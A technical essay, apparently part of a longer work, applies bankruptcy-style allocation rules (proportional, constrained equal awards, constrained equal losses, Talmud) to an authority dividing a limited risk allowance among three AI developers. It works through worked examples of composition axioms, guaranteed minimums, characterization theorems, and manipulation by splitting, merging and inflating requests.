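The first three rules pass because their two steps combine into one. Multiplying every request by 0.7 and then by 4/7 is the same as multiplying it by 0.4. A ceiling of 60 followed by a ceiling of 30 has the same effect as a ceiling of 30 alone, and an equal cut of 20 followed by another of 30 is an equal cut of 50.

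The Talmud rule fails because it switches formulas at half the total requested, and replacing the requests with awards moves that point. Under the original requests, 80 units is less than half of the 200 requested, so the authority uses the formula for severe shortages. The January awards total only 140, and 80 is more than half of that. Each developer gets half of its January award, and the remaining 10 units go to Developer 3, whose loss is still the largest. Developer 3 gets 17.5 units more than it would if the authority divided the 80 units using the original requests.

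The revised awards also depend on the January total, even though the authority has abandoned it. If the authority had first announced 100 units, the Talmud awards would have been 10, 30 and 60, and using those as claims on 80 units would give 5, 22.5 and 52.5.

*Composition up* applies when the total grows. The authority can either start afresh or let everyone keep their earlier awards and divide only the extra units, using the unmet part of each request. The axiom requires the same result:

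R(c, E) = R(c, E′) + R(c − R(c, E′), E − E′).

The same three rules satisfy it. If the allowance rises from 80 to 140, the Talmud awards of 10, 30 and 40 leave unmet requests of 10, 30 and 80. The extra 60 units are half the total unmet requests, so each developer receives half of its own, which is another 5, 15 and 40. Their totals are 15, 45 and 80, whereas a fresh division would give 10, 35 and 95. Developer 3 prefers a fresh division after an increase, but prefers that its earlier award count after a cut.

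Composition up and composition down are duals, so a self-dual rule, one that divides awards and losses in the same way, satisfies both or neither. Either one implies endowment monotonicity. Under composition down, for example, the old awards serve as requests when the total falls, and no award can exceed its request. The converse is false, since the Talmud rule satisfies endowment monotonicity but neither composition axiom.

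### What the authority must specify in advance

An authority that uses the Talmud rule has to announce, before it issues any licence, whether revisions will start from the original requests or from current awards. Otherwise, once the new total is known, each developer will argue for the method that favours it. Starting from the original requests is simpler, since the awards then depend only on the requests and the current total. The authority must keep those requests on file and not let developers amend them after a revision.

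The other three rules make that choice unnecessary, but only if the authority updates every developer's entry in its register or none. Suppose it has replaced only Developer 3's request with the January award when the allowance is cut to 80. The proportional rule would then use requests of 20, 60 and 84 and award 9.8, 29.3 and 41 instead of 8, 24 and 48. CEL would use 20, 60 and 100 and award 0, 20 and 60 instead of 0, 10 and 70. CEA would still award 20, 30 and 30. Thomson describes Ricardo Martínez's axiom of *strong composition down*, which requires the same result for every such mixture of old requests and awards. Thomson considers it very strong, but CEA satisfies it.

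The authority also needs a policy for hazard that developers have already created, because the composition axioms assume that a developer can give back any part of its award. If the cut comes in July instead, the Talmud rule reduces Developer 3's award from 95 units to 40, but Developer 3 may already have created 50. To keep the total within 80, the other two can then share at most 30 units, although the rule awards them a combined 40. A licence that releases the award in monthly portions would reduce this problem.

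Two agencies may also divide separate allowances among the same developers. Harless objects that composition up helps the agencies only if someone decides which goes first. Suppose one agency has 80 units, the other has 60, and both use CEA. If the agency with 80 goes first, it awards 20, 30 and 30, and the other then awards 0, 30 and 30. If the agency with 60 goes first, it awards 20, 20 and 20, and the other then awards 0, 40 and 40. Each developer's combined award is the same either way, but how much of it comes from each agency depends on the order. If both agencies acted at once using the original requests, Developer 1 would receive 20 units from each, twice what it asked for.

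Under the proportional rule, splitting the total between two agencies does not change the combined awards. One agency awards 8, 24 and 48 from 80 units and the other awards 6, 18 and 36 from 60, which add up to the 14, 42 and 84 that a single agency would award from 140. Harless calls this property *endowment additivity* and reports that only the proportional rule has it. It requires each award to grow in proportion to the total, from zero when there is nothing to divide to the full request when the total covers everyone. An authority that has to coordinate several regulators could reasonably want this, but administrative convenience is a weak reason to give more risk to those who ask for more.

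### Guaranteed minimums

A developer that must commit money to a project before it learns its award will want to know the least it can expect. Economists have defined several guaranteed minimums.

A claimant's *minimal right* is whatever would be left if everyone else received their full request, or zero if nothing would be left:

m_i = max(E − (C − c_i), 0).

With an allowance of 80 units, all three developers' minimal rights are zero. With 140, Developer 3's minimal right is 60, because the other two request only 80 in total. Every rule respects minimal rights, because no developer may receive more than it requests and the authority distributes the whole allowance. If the authority held units back, a developer could receive less than its minimal right.

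Awarding minimal rights before dividing the rest can still change the result. With 140 units, Developer 3 would first receive 60. All three developers would then share the remaining 80, with unmet requests of 20, 60 and 60. The final awards under CEL and the Talmud rule do not change. The proportional awards change from 14, 42 and 84 to 11.4, 34.3 and 94.3, and the CEA awards change from 20, 60 and 60 to 20, 30 and 90. The authority would therefore have to decide in advance whether to include this step.

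The *reasonable lower bound* is more useful when the allowance is scarce. It guarantees each of n claimants

min(c_i, E)/n.

With 80 units, Developers 1, 2 and 3 are guaranteed 6.7, 20 and 26.7. CEL breaks the guarantee for the first two, who receive 0 and 10, while the proportional awards of 8, 24 and 48 meet it. With 60 units, however, the proportional rule gives Developers 1 and 2 only 6 and 18, below their guarantees of 6.7 and 20. The proportional rule breaks the guarantee whenever the allowance is less than 1/n of the sum of the requests, so one large request can cause a violation. If Developer 3 asks for 220 units instead of 120, the proportional awards from 80 units are 5.3, 16 and 58.7, which leaves the other two below their guarantees.

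CEA and the Talmud rule always meet the reasonable lower bound. Both give every claimant at least the smaller of half their request and an equal share of the total, which is never less than the bound when there are two or more claimants.

The bound can also serve as a rule. Thomson describes a procedure that awards everyone their lower bound, subtracts these awards from the requests and the total, and repeats. The 80 units run out after three rounds, with final awards of 12.6, 30.4 and 37. Minimal rights cannot be used this way, because they are all zero after the first round.

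Some other guarantees sound protective but can lead to a much harsher division. Suppose the authority promises each developer the smallest award that any order-preserving rule could give it. With 80 units, the promises are 0, 6.7 and 30. If the authority repeats the process with what remains, the total awards approach 0, 10 and 70. Thomson reports a proof by José-Manuel Giménez-Gómez and María del Carmen Marco that this procedure always leads to CEL.

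The *conditional equal division lower bound* guarantees each developer an equal share of the total, or its full request if that is smaller. With 80 units, the three developers are guaranteed 20, 26.7 and 26.7. CEA meets this bound, but the other three rules give Developer 1 less than 20.

*Conditional full compensation* gives small requests stronger protection. If the allowance could cover all requests after every request larger than c_i was lowered to c_i, developer i must receive its full request. For Developer 1, the lowered requests would be 20 each, or 60 in total, so it must receive its 20 units from an allowance of 80. For Developer 2, they would be 20, 60 and 60, so it qualifies only once the allowance reaches 140. CEA satisfies the axiom, but the proportional, CEL and Talmud rules violate it, since they give Developer 1 only 8, 0 and 10 units from an allowance of 80.

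Herrero Blanco and Villar (1998), in *Preeminence and sustainability in bankruptcy problems*, call this protection sustainability and contrast it with preeminence, which requires that very small claims receive nothing. In Thomson's dual version, the test compares the lowered requests with the shortfall. Developer 1's lowered total of 60 is less than the 120 units the developers must give up, so Developer 1 must give up its whole request.

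Guarantees based on requests are open to inflation, but to different degrees:

| Guarantee | Developers 1, 2 and 3 when E = 80 | Effect of raising one's own request |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal right | 0, 0, 0 | None on one's own guarantee, but it can lower others' |
| Reasonable lower bound | 6.7, 20, 26.7 | Rises until the request reaches 80 |
| Conditional equal division | 20, 26.7, 26.7 | Rises until the request reaches 26.7 |
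| Conditional full compensation | 20, none, none | Rises while the request still qualifies, then disappears |

Suppose Developer 2 needs 25 units. If it requests that amount, its reasonable lower bound is only 8.3. Requesting 60 raises the bound to 20, and requesting 80 raises it to 26.7, more than it needs. Conditional full compensation would guarantee the honest request in full, because Developer 2 qualifies with any request up to 30. If it requests 60, it loses that guarantee, although CEA would still award it 30 units. With 140 units available, Developer 2 could raise its request from 60 to 120 and reduce Developer 3's minimal right from 60 to zero, but this would not improve its own minimal right.

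Offering the reasonable lower bound only to developers that request no more than the total would not limit inflated requests if a larger request never reduces an award, as is true of all four rules. A developer requesting 80 units would still be guaranteed 26.7, so one requesting 120 would have to receive at least as much.

### From axioms to rules

Self-duality, composition up and the reasonable lower bound each look acceptable, but no rule satisfies all three. Each pair leads to a different rule:

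| Axioms kept | Resulting rule | Axiom given up |
|---|---|---|
| Self-duality and composition up | Proportional | Reasonable lower bound |
| Self-duality and the reasonable lower bound | Talmud | Composition up |
| Composition up and the reasonable lower bound | CEA | Self-duality |

With more than two claimants, the last two results also require consistency, which prevents settled awards from changing the others.

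The first result is Peyton Young's 1988 theorem. *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for cooperative games by repeated halving, and the same argument works here. When the allowance is half the sum of the requests, the shortfall equals the allowance. Self-duality then requires each developer's loss to equal its award, so each gets half its request. In the example, an allowance of 100 is divided into 10, 30 and 60. If the allowance rises to 150, composition up allows the authority to divide the extra 50 separately. The unmet requests are also 10, 30 and 60, and 50 is half their sum, so the developers get another 5, 15 and 30, which brings their awards to three quarters of their requests. By self-duality, an allowance of 50 must give each developer one quarter of its request.

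Further halving fixes the awards at totals that are arbitrarily close together. Developer 1 must get 7.5 from 75 units and 8.75 from 87.5 units. Composition implies that no award falls as the total rises, so its award from 80 units lies between these figures. Finer steps narrow it to 8.

Young's theorem gives an authority a reason to use the proportional rule if the authority accepts both axioms on other grounds. Composition matters if the allowance changes often, but much less if the authority sets it only once a year. Self-duality treats permission and reduction symmetrically, which an authority could reject because a unit of permission benefits a developer, while a unit of reduction protects the public. Neither axiom refers to the developers' needs or the quality of their safeguards.

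The Talmud result builds on the two-claimant argument for the contested garment rule. Under self-duality, the reasonable lower bound applies to losses as well as awards. With two claimants, the bounds together allow only one division.

With three developers and 80 units, the same bounds allow a much wider range of awards. Developer 1 must get between 6.7 and 13.3 units, Developer 2 between 20 and 40, and Developer 3 between 26.7 and 80. The proportional awards also satisfy these bounds, which is why the theorem needs consistency to extend the result from pairs to larger groups. *The Talmud Rule and the Securement of Agents' Awards* (Moreno-Ternero and Villar, 2003) also assumes a weak form of path independence, a property related to composition. The 2004 version that Thomson reports omits this assumption. *A strategic justification of the Talmud rule* (Moreno-Ternero, Tsay and Yeh) uses consistency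 and similar lower and upper bounds to design a game that supports the rule.

An authority that accepts the Talmud theorem has a reason to guarantee both a minimum award and a minimum reduction. But the size of the guarantee is a choice. The bound of 1/n isn't based on how much a project needs. With ten developers, one that requests 20 units would be guaranteed only 2.

If the authority keeps the reasonable lower bound but replaces self-duality with composition up, it gets CEA, as Chun-Hsien Yeh showed in 2008. Suppose the authority divides 80 units between Developers 2 and 3 in instalments. While an instalment is no larger than either unmet request, the bound guarantees each developer half of it. An instalment of 60 gives them 30 each and another of 20 gives them 10 each, so each ends with 40. The Talmud rule would award 30 and 50. Because small instalments turn a modest guarantee into equal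 division, an authority that regards the bound as a bare minimum may not want to combine it with composition up.

Herrero Blanco and Villar derive CEA from conditional full compensation, composition down and equal treatment of equals. With 140 units, Developers 1 and 2 qualify for full compensation and receive 20 and 60, which leaves 60 for Developer 3. If the allowance falls to 80, composition down lets the authority use these awards as requests. Developer 1 still qualifies for its 20 units. Developers 2 and 3 have equal requests of 60, so equal treatment of equals requires that they get 30 each.

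The version of this theorem that Thomson attributes to their 2002 article does not assume equal treatment. If Developer 3 fell behind Developer 2 after a cut, a slightly deeper cut would protect Developer 3's smaller award in full and make the two equal again. So no gap can open between them as the total falls.

This result does not need composition either. Thomson reports another theorem by Yeh, for two claimants, in which conditional full compensation leads to CEA if raising a request never reduces the award. Suppose Developers 2 and 3 share 80 units. Each could get 40 by asking for 40, so neither can get less by asking for more, and each must receive exactly 40. All four rules reward or ignore larger requests, so the protection of small requests is the main reason the theorem leads to CEA.

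Whether small requests deserve that protection is a value judgement. Replacing conditional full compensation and composition down with their duals, preeminence and composition up, gives CEL, which puts the largest requests first. *The Three Musketeers* (Herrero, 2000) compares the proportional rule, CEA and CEL to identify the real problems each one suits. It characterizes each rule by three axioms, two of which are common to all three rules, so an authority that accepts the common axioms still has to choose the third. A small request for risk may come from a developer that has excellent safeguards, runs a minor project or has underestimated its hazard, and conditional full compensation protects all three equally.

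## Splitting and merging claimants

Protecting small requests gives a developer with a large request a reason to present it as several small ones. Developer 3 could file through two subsidiaries that request 60 units each. Developers 1 and 2 could instead file one joint request for 80 units. Either step can change the awards without changing anyone's plans, the total requested or the allowance.

A rule is *non-manipulable by splitting* if no claimant can get more in total by dividing its request among several claimants. It is *non-manipulable by merging* if no group can get more in total by filing a single request for the sum of its members' requests. The table shows what happens in the example when E = 80.

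| Rule | Developer 3 files one request of 120 | Developer 3 files two requests of 60 | Developers 1 and 2 file separately | Developers 1 and 2 file jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 48 | 48 | 32 | 32 |
| CEA | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| CEL | 70 | 53.3 | 10 | 20 |
| Talmud | 40 | 46.7 | 40 | 40 |

After the split, the four requests are 20, 60, 60 and 60. CEA gives each 20 units. CEL gives nothing to Developer 1 and 26.7 to each of the others, while the Talmud rule gives Developer 1 half its request, or 10, and each of the others 23.3. Developer 3's gains come from Developer 2, whose award falls from 30 to 20 under CEA and from 30 to 23.3 under the Talmud rule.

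Under CEA, Developer 3 could gain more by splitting into more than two subsidiaries. If it spread its 120-unit claim over 14 subsidiaries, CEA would give each of the 16 claimants 5 units. Developer 3 would collect 70 units, and Developers 1 and 2 would receive 5 each. Under CEL, claimants can gain by merging instead. If Developers 1 and 3 filed jointly for 140 units, they would receive the whole allowance, and Developer 2 would lose the 10 units it would get if they filed separately.

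Whether claimants can split or merge depends on the setting. *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (De Frutos, 1999) gives the example of a bank that transfers parts of its claim to subsidiary banks. With income tax, a married couple may be able to choose between joint and separate returns, but one person cannot split into two taxpayers. AI developers could plausibly both split and merge, since they can set up subsidiaries and form joint ventures.

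### Why some rules reward splitting

CEA gives every filing an equal share, up to the amount requested, so a developer wants to split its claim into many filings. Under CEL, each filing takes a separate cut, so the developer wants to merge its claims into few filings.

De Frutos turns this into a general test for parametric rules, which set each award by a function f(c_i, λ). Claimants never gain by merging if f is concave in the request, and never gain by splitting if f is convex. Concave means that each further unit of request adds no more to the award than the unit before it, and convex means that it adds at least as much. CEA is concave, CEL is convex, and the proportional rule is linear, so it is both.

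A concave f that starts at zero gives two requests of 60 at least as much in total as one request of 120 at the same λ. In the example, the CEA ceiling of 30 would give Developer 3's two subsidiaries 30 each. The four awards would then total 110 units, so the authority has to lower the ceiling, which cannot raise the other developers' awards. Since the total stays at 80, whatever the others lose goes to Developer 3. The same steps in reverse show that merging cannot increase the merged developers' combined award.

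De Frutos also states the converse, that only concave rules resist merging. That is too strong, because the argument needs only that a merged request never gets more than its parts would at the same λ. A function that awards 1 unit to requests of 1 or 2 units and 2 units to a request of 3 is not concave, but requests of 1 and 2 get 2 units in total whether or not they merge. Biung-Ghi Ju's *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems* (2003) also treats splitting and merging separately. Among consistent, continuous rules that treat equals equally, it characterizes those that resist splitting one request into two and those that resist merging two into one.

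These results pose a problem for an authority that wants to favour small requests, because a rule that covers a larger fraction of small requests than of large ones gives developers a reason to split their requests. The guaranteed baseline proposed by Bandyopadhyay and colleagues has this problem even when the authority fixes it in advance. With a baseline of 20 units, Developer 3 gets 34.3 units if it files one request and 40 if it splits that request in two, because each filing receives its own baseline.

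### The Talmud rule and the TAL family

The Talmud rule switches from CEA to CEL when the allowance reaches half the total requested, so it discourages merging below that point and splitting above it. At E = 140, Developer 3 loses by splitting because its award falls from 95 to 86.7. Developers 1 and 2 gain by merging because their combined award rises from 45 to 50.

The gain from splitting a claim can be large. De Frutos considers four creditors who are owed 100, 200, 300 and 400 and share an estate of 400. The largest creditor receives 125 under the Talmud rule, but 175 if it divides its claim into two claims of 200.

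Juan Moreno-Ternero extended this result to the whole TAL family in 2007. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* reports that a TAL rule resists merging when E/C is below its parameter θ and splitting when E/C is above it. This follows from De Frutos's test, because the rule's formula is concave in the request in the first case and convex in the second. When E/C equals θ, awards are proportional to requests, so the rule resists both.

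In the example, E/C is 0.4:

| θ | Developer 3 files once | Developer 3 files two requests of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 60 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 48 |
| ½ (Talmud) | 40 | 46.7 |
| ¾ | 32.5 | 43.3 |

A higher θ thus protects against merging in more problems and against splitting in fewer. Splitting and merging leave C unchanged, so nobody can use them to move the allowance across the switch. A developer that has to file before it knows E/C also risks losing units by splitting or merging. Under the Talmud rule, Developer 3 gains 6.7 units by splitting if the allowance turns out to be 80 and loses 8.3 if it is 140.

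That uncertainty offers weak protection when developers choose their own requests. If each developer expects the others to request far more than the allowance, it will expect E/C to be low, which is when splitting is advantageous.

### Why only the proportional rule resists both

O'Neill proved that the proportional rule is the only one under which claimants cannot gain by splitting or merging their claims, provided that the rule also treats equal claims equally, is continuous at one point or more, and is unaffected by claimants who claim nothing. Youngsub Chun later showed that the last condition is unnecessary. De Frutos proved that none of the three is needed if the rule covers any number of claimants.

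The proof starts from the fact that, if neither splitting nor merging can ever pay, dividing a request must leave its total award exactly the same. Suppose all the developers except Developer 2 merge. Their combined award cannot change, so Developer 2's award cannot change either. It therefore depends only on Developer 2's own request, the total requested and the allowance, and not on how the rest of the requests are distributed. Holding C and E fixed, write g(c) for the award to a request of c. Since a developer may divide its request into any two parts a and b,

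g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b).

Every request in the example can be split into requests of 20 units, which gives Developer 1 one request, Developer 2 three and Developer 3 six. All ten are equal, so each receives a tenth of the allowance, which is 8 units. Merging each developer's requests again gives awards of 8, 24 and 48 units, the same as the proportional awards. The same method shows that a request for any exact fraction of C, such as three tenths, must receive the same fraction of E.

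Some requests are not exact fractions of C. But g never falls as the request grows, because the added part cannot have a negative award. A request between two exact fractions must therefore receive an award between theirs, and because those fractions can be arbitrarily close together, g(c) must equal cE/C.

The step with ten equal requests relies on equal treatment, which de Frutos derives from the other two properties. Without equal treatment, an authority might serve developers in order of registration number. A developer registered third could then set up a subsidiary under an unused lower number and move to the front of the queue. Any advantage attached to a name gives developers a reason to split in this way.

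Guarding only against the crudest manipulation, in which a developer files several identical requests, gives an authority little more choice of rule than the theorem allows. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) shows that the proportional rule is still the only one that resists both merging and splitting when only identical claimants can merge and a claimant can split only into identical ones. This result requires that awards either never fall as the claimant's own request rises or vary continuously with the requests.

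The theorem also shows the effect of free splitting under CEA. If every developer divided its request into one-unit filings, each of the 200 filings would receive 0.4 units. The developers' awards would again be 8, 24 and 48, and the authority would have to process 200 filings instead of three.

### Moving requests between developers

Developers can also gain by transferring claims among themselves, without changing the number of filings. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) considers three creditors with claims of 1, 3 and 3 and an estate of 6. CEA awards them 1, 2.5 and 2.5. If the second creditor transfers one unit of its claim to the first, the claims become 2, 2 and 3, and each creditor receives 2. The first two creditors then have 4 between them instead of 3.5. The second creditor loses 0.5, but the first gains 1 and can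 compensate the second.

In the AI example, Developer 3 could transfer 10 units of its request to Developer 1, perhaps by handing over a small project. The requests would then be 30, 60 and 110, and CEA would give everyone 26.7 units. Developers 1 and 3 would together gain 3.3 units, which Developer 2 would lose. Under CEL, the pair would gain 5 units by instead moving 10 units from Developer 1 to Developer 3. The requests would then be 10, 60 and 130, and the awards 0, 5 and 75.

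Ju and colleagues study *reallocation-proofness*, which requires that no group be able to change its total award by redistributing its members' requests. They prove that, under a mild condition that keeps awards from varying without limit, every such rule has the form

x_i = A_i(C, E) + (c_i/C) · W(C, E) · E.

The term A_i may depend on who the claimant is, but not on how much it requests. The other term is proportional to the request. Equal division fits this form, where A_i is an equal share of E and W is zero. Under equal division, claimants can't gain by transferring requests among themselves, but a developer can gain by splitting its request into two filings, because each filing gets a share.

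In a claims problem, nobody may receive more than they request, so a developer that requests nothing must receive nothing. A_i must therefore be zero for everyone, and only the proportional rule remains. This result requires at least three claimants, because two claimants always receive all of E between them however they rearrange their requests. Ju and colleagues also show that ruling out gains for pairs is enough, which matters in practice because they expect small groups to arrange such transfers more easily.

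An authority might also keep separate allowances for different hazards, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and some projects would draw on several of them. Acosta-Vega, Algaba and Sánchez-Soriano (2022) extend the proportional rule to such cases in *On proportionality in multi-issue problems with crossed claims*. Their rule covers the same fraction of every request until one allowance runs out, then continues with the claimants that do not need that allowance. The rule resists splitting, but they establish its resistance to merging only for claimants that draw on the same allowances.

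### Defining the claimant by common control

An authority that prefers another rule can decide who counts as one claimant. If it adds up the requests of all entities under common control before applying the rule, the requests from Developer 3's subsidiaries again become a single request for 120 units. Developer 3 then receives its original 30 units under CEA.

This replaces a mathematical property with a legal test, which the authority would have to write and enforce. The test is easy to apply to majority ownership. It is harder to apply to a laboratory whose largest investor supplies most of its computing power but has few votes, or to two companies that train a model together. The authority would need access to domestic and foreign ownership records, a way to assign the requests of joint ventures, and a penalty for hiding links. Developers would have to report changes in ownership. The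 same question arises for states, since the European Union could file as one claimant or as 27 member states.

The choice of rule determines how much developers can gain from the outcome of the common-control test. Suppose 80 units are available and it is unclear whether Developers 1 and 2 are under common control. Under CEA, they gain 10 units if the authority treats them as separate, so they have a reason to hide their links. Under CEL, they gain 10 units if it treats them as one, so they have a reason to exaggerate their links. Under the proportional rule, they gain nothing either way.

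The authority may also discover common control too late. If it learns in December that Developer 3 controlled both subsidiaries, it can fine the company but cannot undo the hazard the company has already created. A common control test also does not cover transfers between independent companies. The authority would have to address those by restricting changes to requests after filing or by examining side payments.

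### Splitting is not inflation

The proportional rule's resistance to splitting does not protect it against strategic requests in general, because the axioms apply only when the filings still add up to the original request. If Developer 3 keeps its request of 120 and has a subsidiary request another 100 for a project that nobody plans to run, the total requested rises to 300, and the proportional rule awards the two filings 58.7 units instead of 48. A single inflated request for 220 would receive the same award, so combining the filings under a common control test would not help. Under CEA, by contrast, raising the single request to 220 would leave Developer 3 at 30 units, while adding the second filing would bring it to 40.

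## Inflated requests when nothing checks them

Inflating a request is easier than setting up a subsidiary, which takes lawyers and a second filing, because the developer only has to write a bigger number on the form. Suppose the authority accepts any number a developer writes, without audits or penalties, and Developer 2 raises its request from 60 to 120 units without changing its plans.

| Rule | Awards before | Awards after | Developer 2's gain |
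|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8, 24, 48 | 6.2, 36.9, 36.9 | 12.9 |
| CEA | 20, 30, 30 | 20, 30, 30 | 0 |
| CEL | 0, 10, 70 | 0, 40, 40 | 30 |
| Talmud | 10, 30, 40 | 10, 35, 35 | 5 |

Developer 3 bears most or all of the loss. Under CEL it loses 30 of its 70 units, even though its request and project haven't changed.

### Claims monotonicity

*Claims monotonicity*, the weaker form of strict claim monotonicity, requires only that a claimant's award not fall when its own request rises and everything else stays the same. If c_−i stands for the other claimants' requests, then for any c_i′ larger than c_i,

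R_i(c_i′, c_−i, E) ≥ R_i(c_i, c_−i, E).

All four rules satisfy this axiom. At any given value of the common number that sets the awards, a larger request never gets a smaller award. If a developer raised its request and got less, the common number must have changed in the direction that lowers awards. No other developer could then get more, so the awards would add up to less than E, but they must add up to exactly E.

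The axiom is well justified, because a developer that discovers its project is more hazardous than it thought would keep quiet if it lost units by reporting this. But the axiom also protects a developer that makes up such a discovery. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* describes this as an inherent tension between fairness and incentives.

Thomson discusses further axioms that limit the effect of a larger claim. When one claimant's claim increases, one axiom prevents the other claimants from gaining, and another prevents that claimant's award from rising by more than the increase. Under CEA, a developer with a small request can reach this upper limit, gaining a full unit for each extra unit it requests. The next table shows the units each developer gains per extra unit requested, for small increases from the requests of 20, 60 and 120.

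| Rule | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| CEA | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CEL | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Talmud | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the proportional rule, a small increase in a developer's request raises its award by (E/C) × (C − c_i)/C per unit. This gain shrinks as the request grows but never reaches zero, so a developer can always get more by asking for more. If Developer 2 asked for 1,260 units, it would get 72 of the 80.

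Under the other rules, asking for more helps a developer only below or above a certain threshold. Under CEA, Developer 1 gains one unit for each extra unit it requests until it asks for 26.7, and nothing after that. Under the Talmud rule, Developer 2 gains by asking for more until its request reaches 70. Under CEL, Developer 1 gains only when it asks for more than 50 units.

If every developer inflates its request by the same factor, the proportional rule gives the same awards as before. Requests of 200, 600 and 1,200 still lead to awards of 8, 24 and 48 units, but the authority can no longer tell from the requests how much risk each developer plans to create. A developer that stays honest while others inflate gets a smaller award. If only Developers 2 and 3 multiply their requests by ten, Developer 1's award falls from 8 units to 0.9.

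A developer can gain by inflating its request even when the allowance covers everyone's true needs. Suppose 80 units are available, the true needs are 20, 25 and 20, and Developers 1 and 3 report theirs honestly. Developer 2 can ask for 40 and receive all of it under any rule, because the requests add up to exactly 80. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* notes that no allocation rule can remove this incentive, and restricts its analysis to cases where true claims exceed the amount being divided.

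### Capping requests at the total

The simplest safeguard is to cap each request at the whole allowance, which would lower Developer 3's request from 120 units to 80. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* includes this cap in its model.

*Claims truncation invariance* requires that such a cap make no difference to the awards:

R(c, E) = R(min(c, E), E),

where min(c, E) replaces every request above E with E.

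| Rule | Requests of 20, 60 and 120 | Requests of 20, 60 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8, 24, 48 | 10, 30, 40 |
| CEA | 20, 30, 30 | 20, 30, 30 |
| CEL | 0, 10, 70 | 0, 30, 50 |
| Talmud | 10, 30, 40 | 10, 30, 40 |

CEA satisfies claims truncation invariance because its ceiling is never higher than E. The Talmud rule satisfies it because the rule can be calculated from a cooperative game built from the claims problem. In this game, each group of claimants has a value equal to its minimal right, which is whatever is left, if anything, after everyone else receives their full claims. *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules* (2013) cites a theorem that a rule can be calculated from this game alone exactly when it satisfies claims truncation invariance.

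The three developers together have a value of 80 in this game. Without Developer 2, the other two have a value of 20, and the difference of 60 equals Developer 2's request. Without Developer 3, the other two have a value of zero, so the difference is 80, although Developer 3 requested 120. The game therefore counts each request only up to E. The Talmud awards are the nucleolus of this game, so they can't depend on the 40 units that Developer 3 requested above E.

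The authority may also want composition up, which lets it divide an increase in the allowance separately. *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (Ertemel, 2026) cites a theorem by Nir Dagan that CEA is the only rule that satisfies both composition up and truncation invariance and treats equals equally. Suppose the authority hands out the 80 units one at a time. As long as each developer still lacks at least one unit, every unmet request counts as one unit, so all three developers must receive equal shares until one has its full request, as under CEA.

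Capping requests at E limits inflation but doesn't end it. Under the capped proportional rule, Developer 2 can still raise its award from 30 to 35.6 by requesting 80 instead of 60. Developer 1 can gain even more, getting 29.1 units instead of 10 by requesting 80 instead of 20. The cap doesn't change awards under CEA or the Talmud rule, because requested units above E never affected them. Developer 2's gain of 5 units under the Talmud rule comes entirely from raising its request from 60 to 70.

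The authority could set the cap lower than E. With a cap of 60, the requests count as 20, 60 and 60, and the proportional awards are 11.4, 34.3 and 34.3. With a cap of 30, they count as 20, 30 and 30, which add up to exactly 80. Every rule then gives each developer its capped request in full, which is also its CEA award. But lowering the cap also discards information about honest developers with large projects.

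### Developers that can use only so much

Whether CEA prevents inflated requests depends on what developers could do with extra units. Suppose first that a developer has no use for allowance beyond its true need, because it cannot sell the extra units, save them for next year or use them to avoid the cost of a safeguard. Asking for exactly what it needs is then optimal under CEA.

If Developers 1 and 3 request 20 and 120 units, Developer 2 can obtain any award from 0 to 30 units by varying its own request, but never more than 30. That limit depends only on the other two requests. If Developer 2 needs less than 30 units, it can request what it needs and receive it. If it needs more, an honest request gets it the maximum of 30. The same reasoning applies to every developer, whether or not the others are honest. The rule is therefore *strategy-proof*, meaning that telling the truth is always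 a best choice whatever others report.

The other three rules lack this property, even when surplus units are useless. Suppose Developer 2 needs only 25 units, while the others still ask for 20 and 120.

| Rule | Developer 2's award if it asks for 25 | Request that would give it 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 12.1 | 63.6 |
| CEA | 25 | 25 |
| CEL | 0 | 90 |
| Talmud | 12.5 | 50 |

Under the proportional rule, Developer 2 could therefore need only about 24 units and have made its original request of 60 in order to get them. Under CEL, it would have to request more than three times its need.

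Economists call CEA the *uniform rule* in this setting. Yves Sprumont introduced it to the axiomatic literature in 1991 for people with single-peaked preferences, who want more of a good up to some ideal amount and less beyond it. Ertemel reports Sprumont's theorem that this is the only rule that is strategy-proof, is efficient and ignores claimants' names.

The uniform rule and CEA differ when the total is more than the developers need. If the three developers need 20, 25 and 20 units, the uniform rule would give each of them 26.7, because Sprumont's problem requires all 80 units to be distributed. In the claims model, nobody receives more than they request, so 15 units would remain unused. Leaving them unused is clearly better for a risk allowance, and honesty is still optimal because everyone gets what they need.

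Strategy-proofness is demanding because it rules out even lies that would help only someone who knew everyone else's request. *Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* (2024) replaces it with a weaker condition that rules out only *obvious manipulations*. A profitable lie is an obvious manipulation if every outcome it could lead to is better for the liar than some outcome that honesty could lead to. The idea is that people who know little about others' requests will notice only such lies.

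The weaker condition still leads to the uniform rule if the authority adds efficiency, consistency and an *equal division guarantee*, which means that anyone whose ideal amount is exactly an equal share of the total receives it. Suppose the authority instead filled the smallest requests first. Developer 1 would receive 20 units, Developer 2 would receive 60 and Developer 3 would receive nothing. This rule meets the guarantee, so Developer 3 could ask for an equal share, 26.7 units, and be certain of getting it. Developer 3 could see that this is better than risking getting nothing, even without any information about the others.

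*Obvious manipulations, consistency, and the uniform rule* extends this argument. Under the axioms, anyone who wants at least an equal share must receive at least that much, because otherwise they could safely ask for exactly an equal share. Those who want less than an equal share must get the full amount they want. Once they leave with it, consistency allows the same argument to be repeated for the remaining claimants, which produces the uniform rule's awards.

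Even when each developer can use only a limited number of units, CEA does not fully protect against false requests. Developer 3 could still collect more by splitting its request among subsidiaries. Honest requests are also only weakly optimal when surplus units are useless but harmless. If Developer 2 needs 25 units and asks for 60, it gets 30. The extra 5 units neither help nor harm it, but Developer 3 loses 5 units it could have used. In Sprumont's model, a surplus makes its owner worse off, so the owner has a positive reason not to ask for it.

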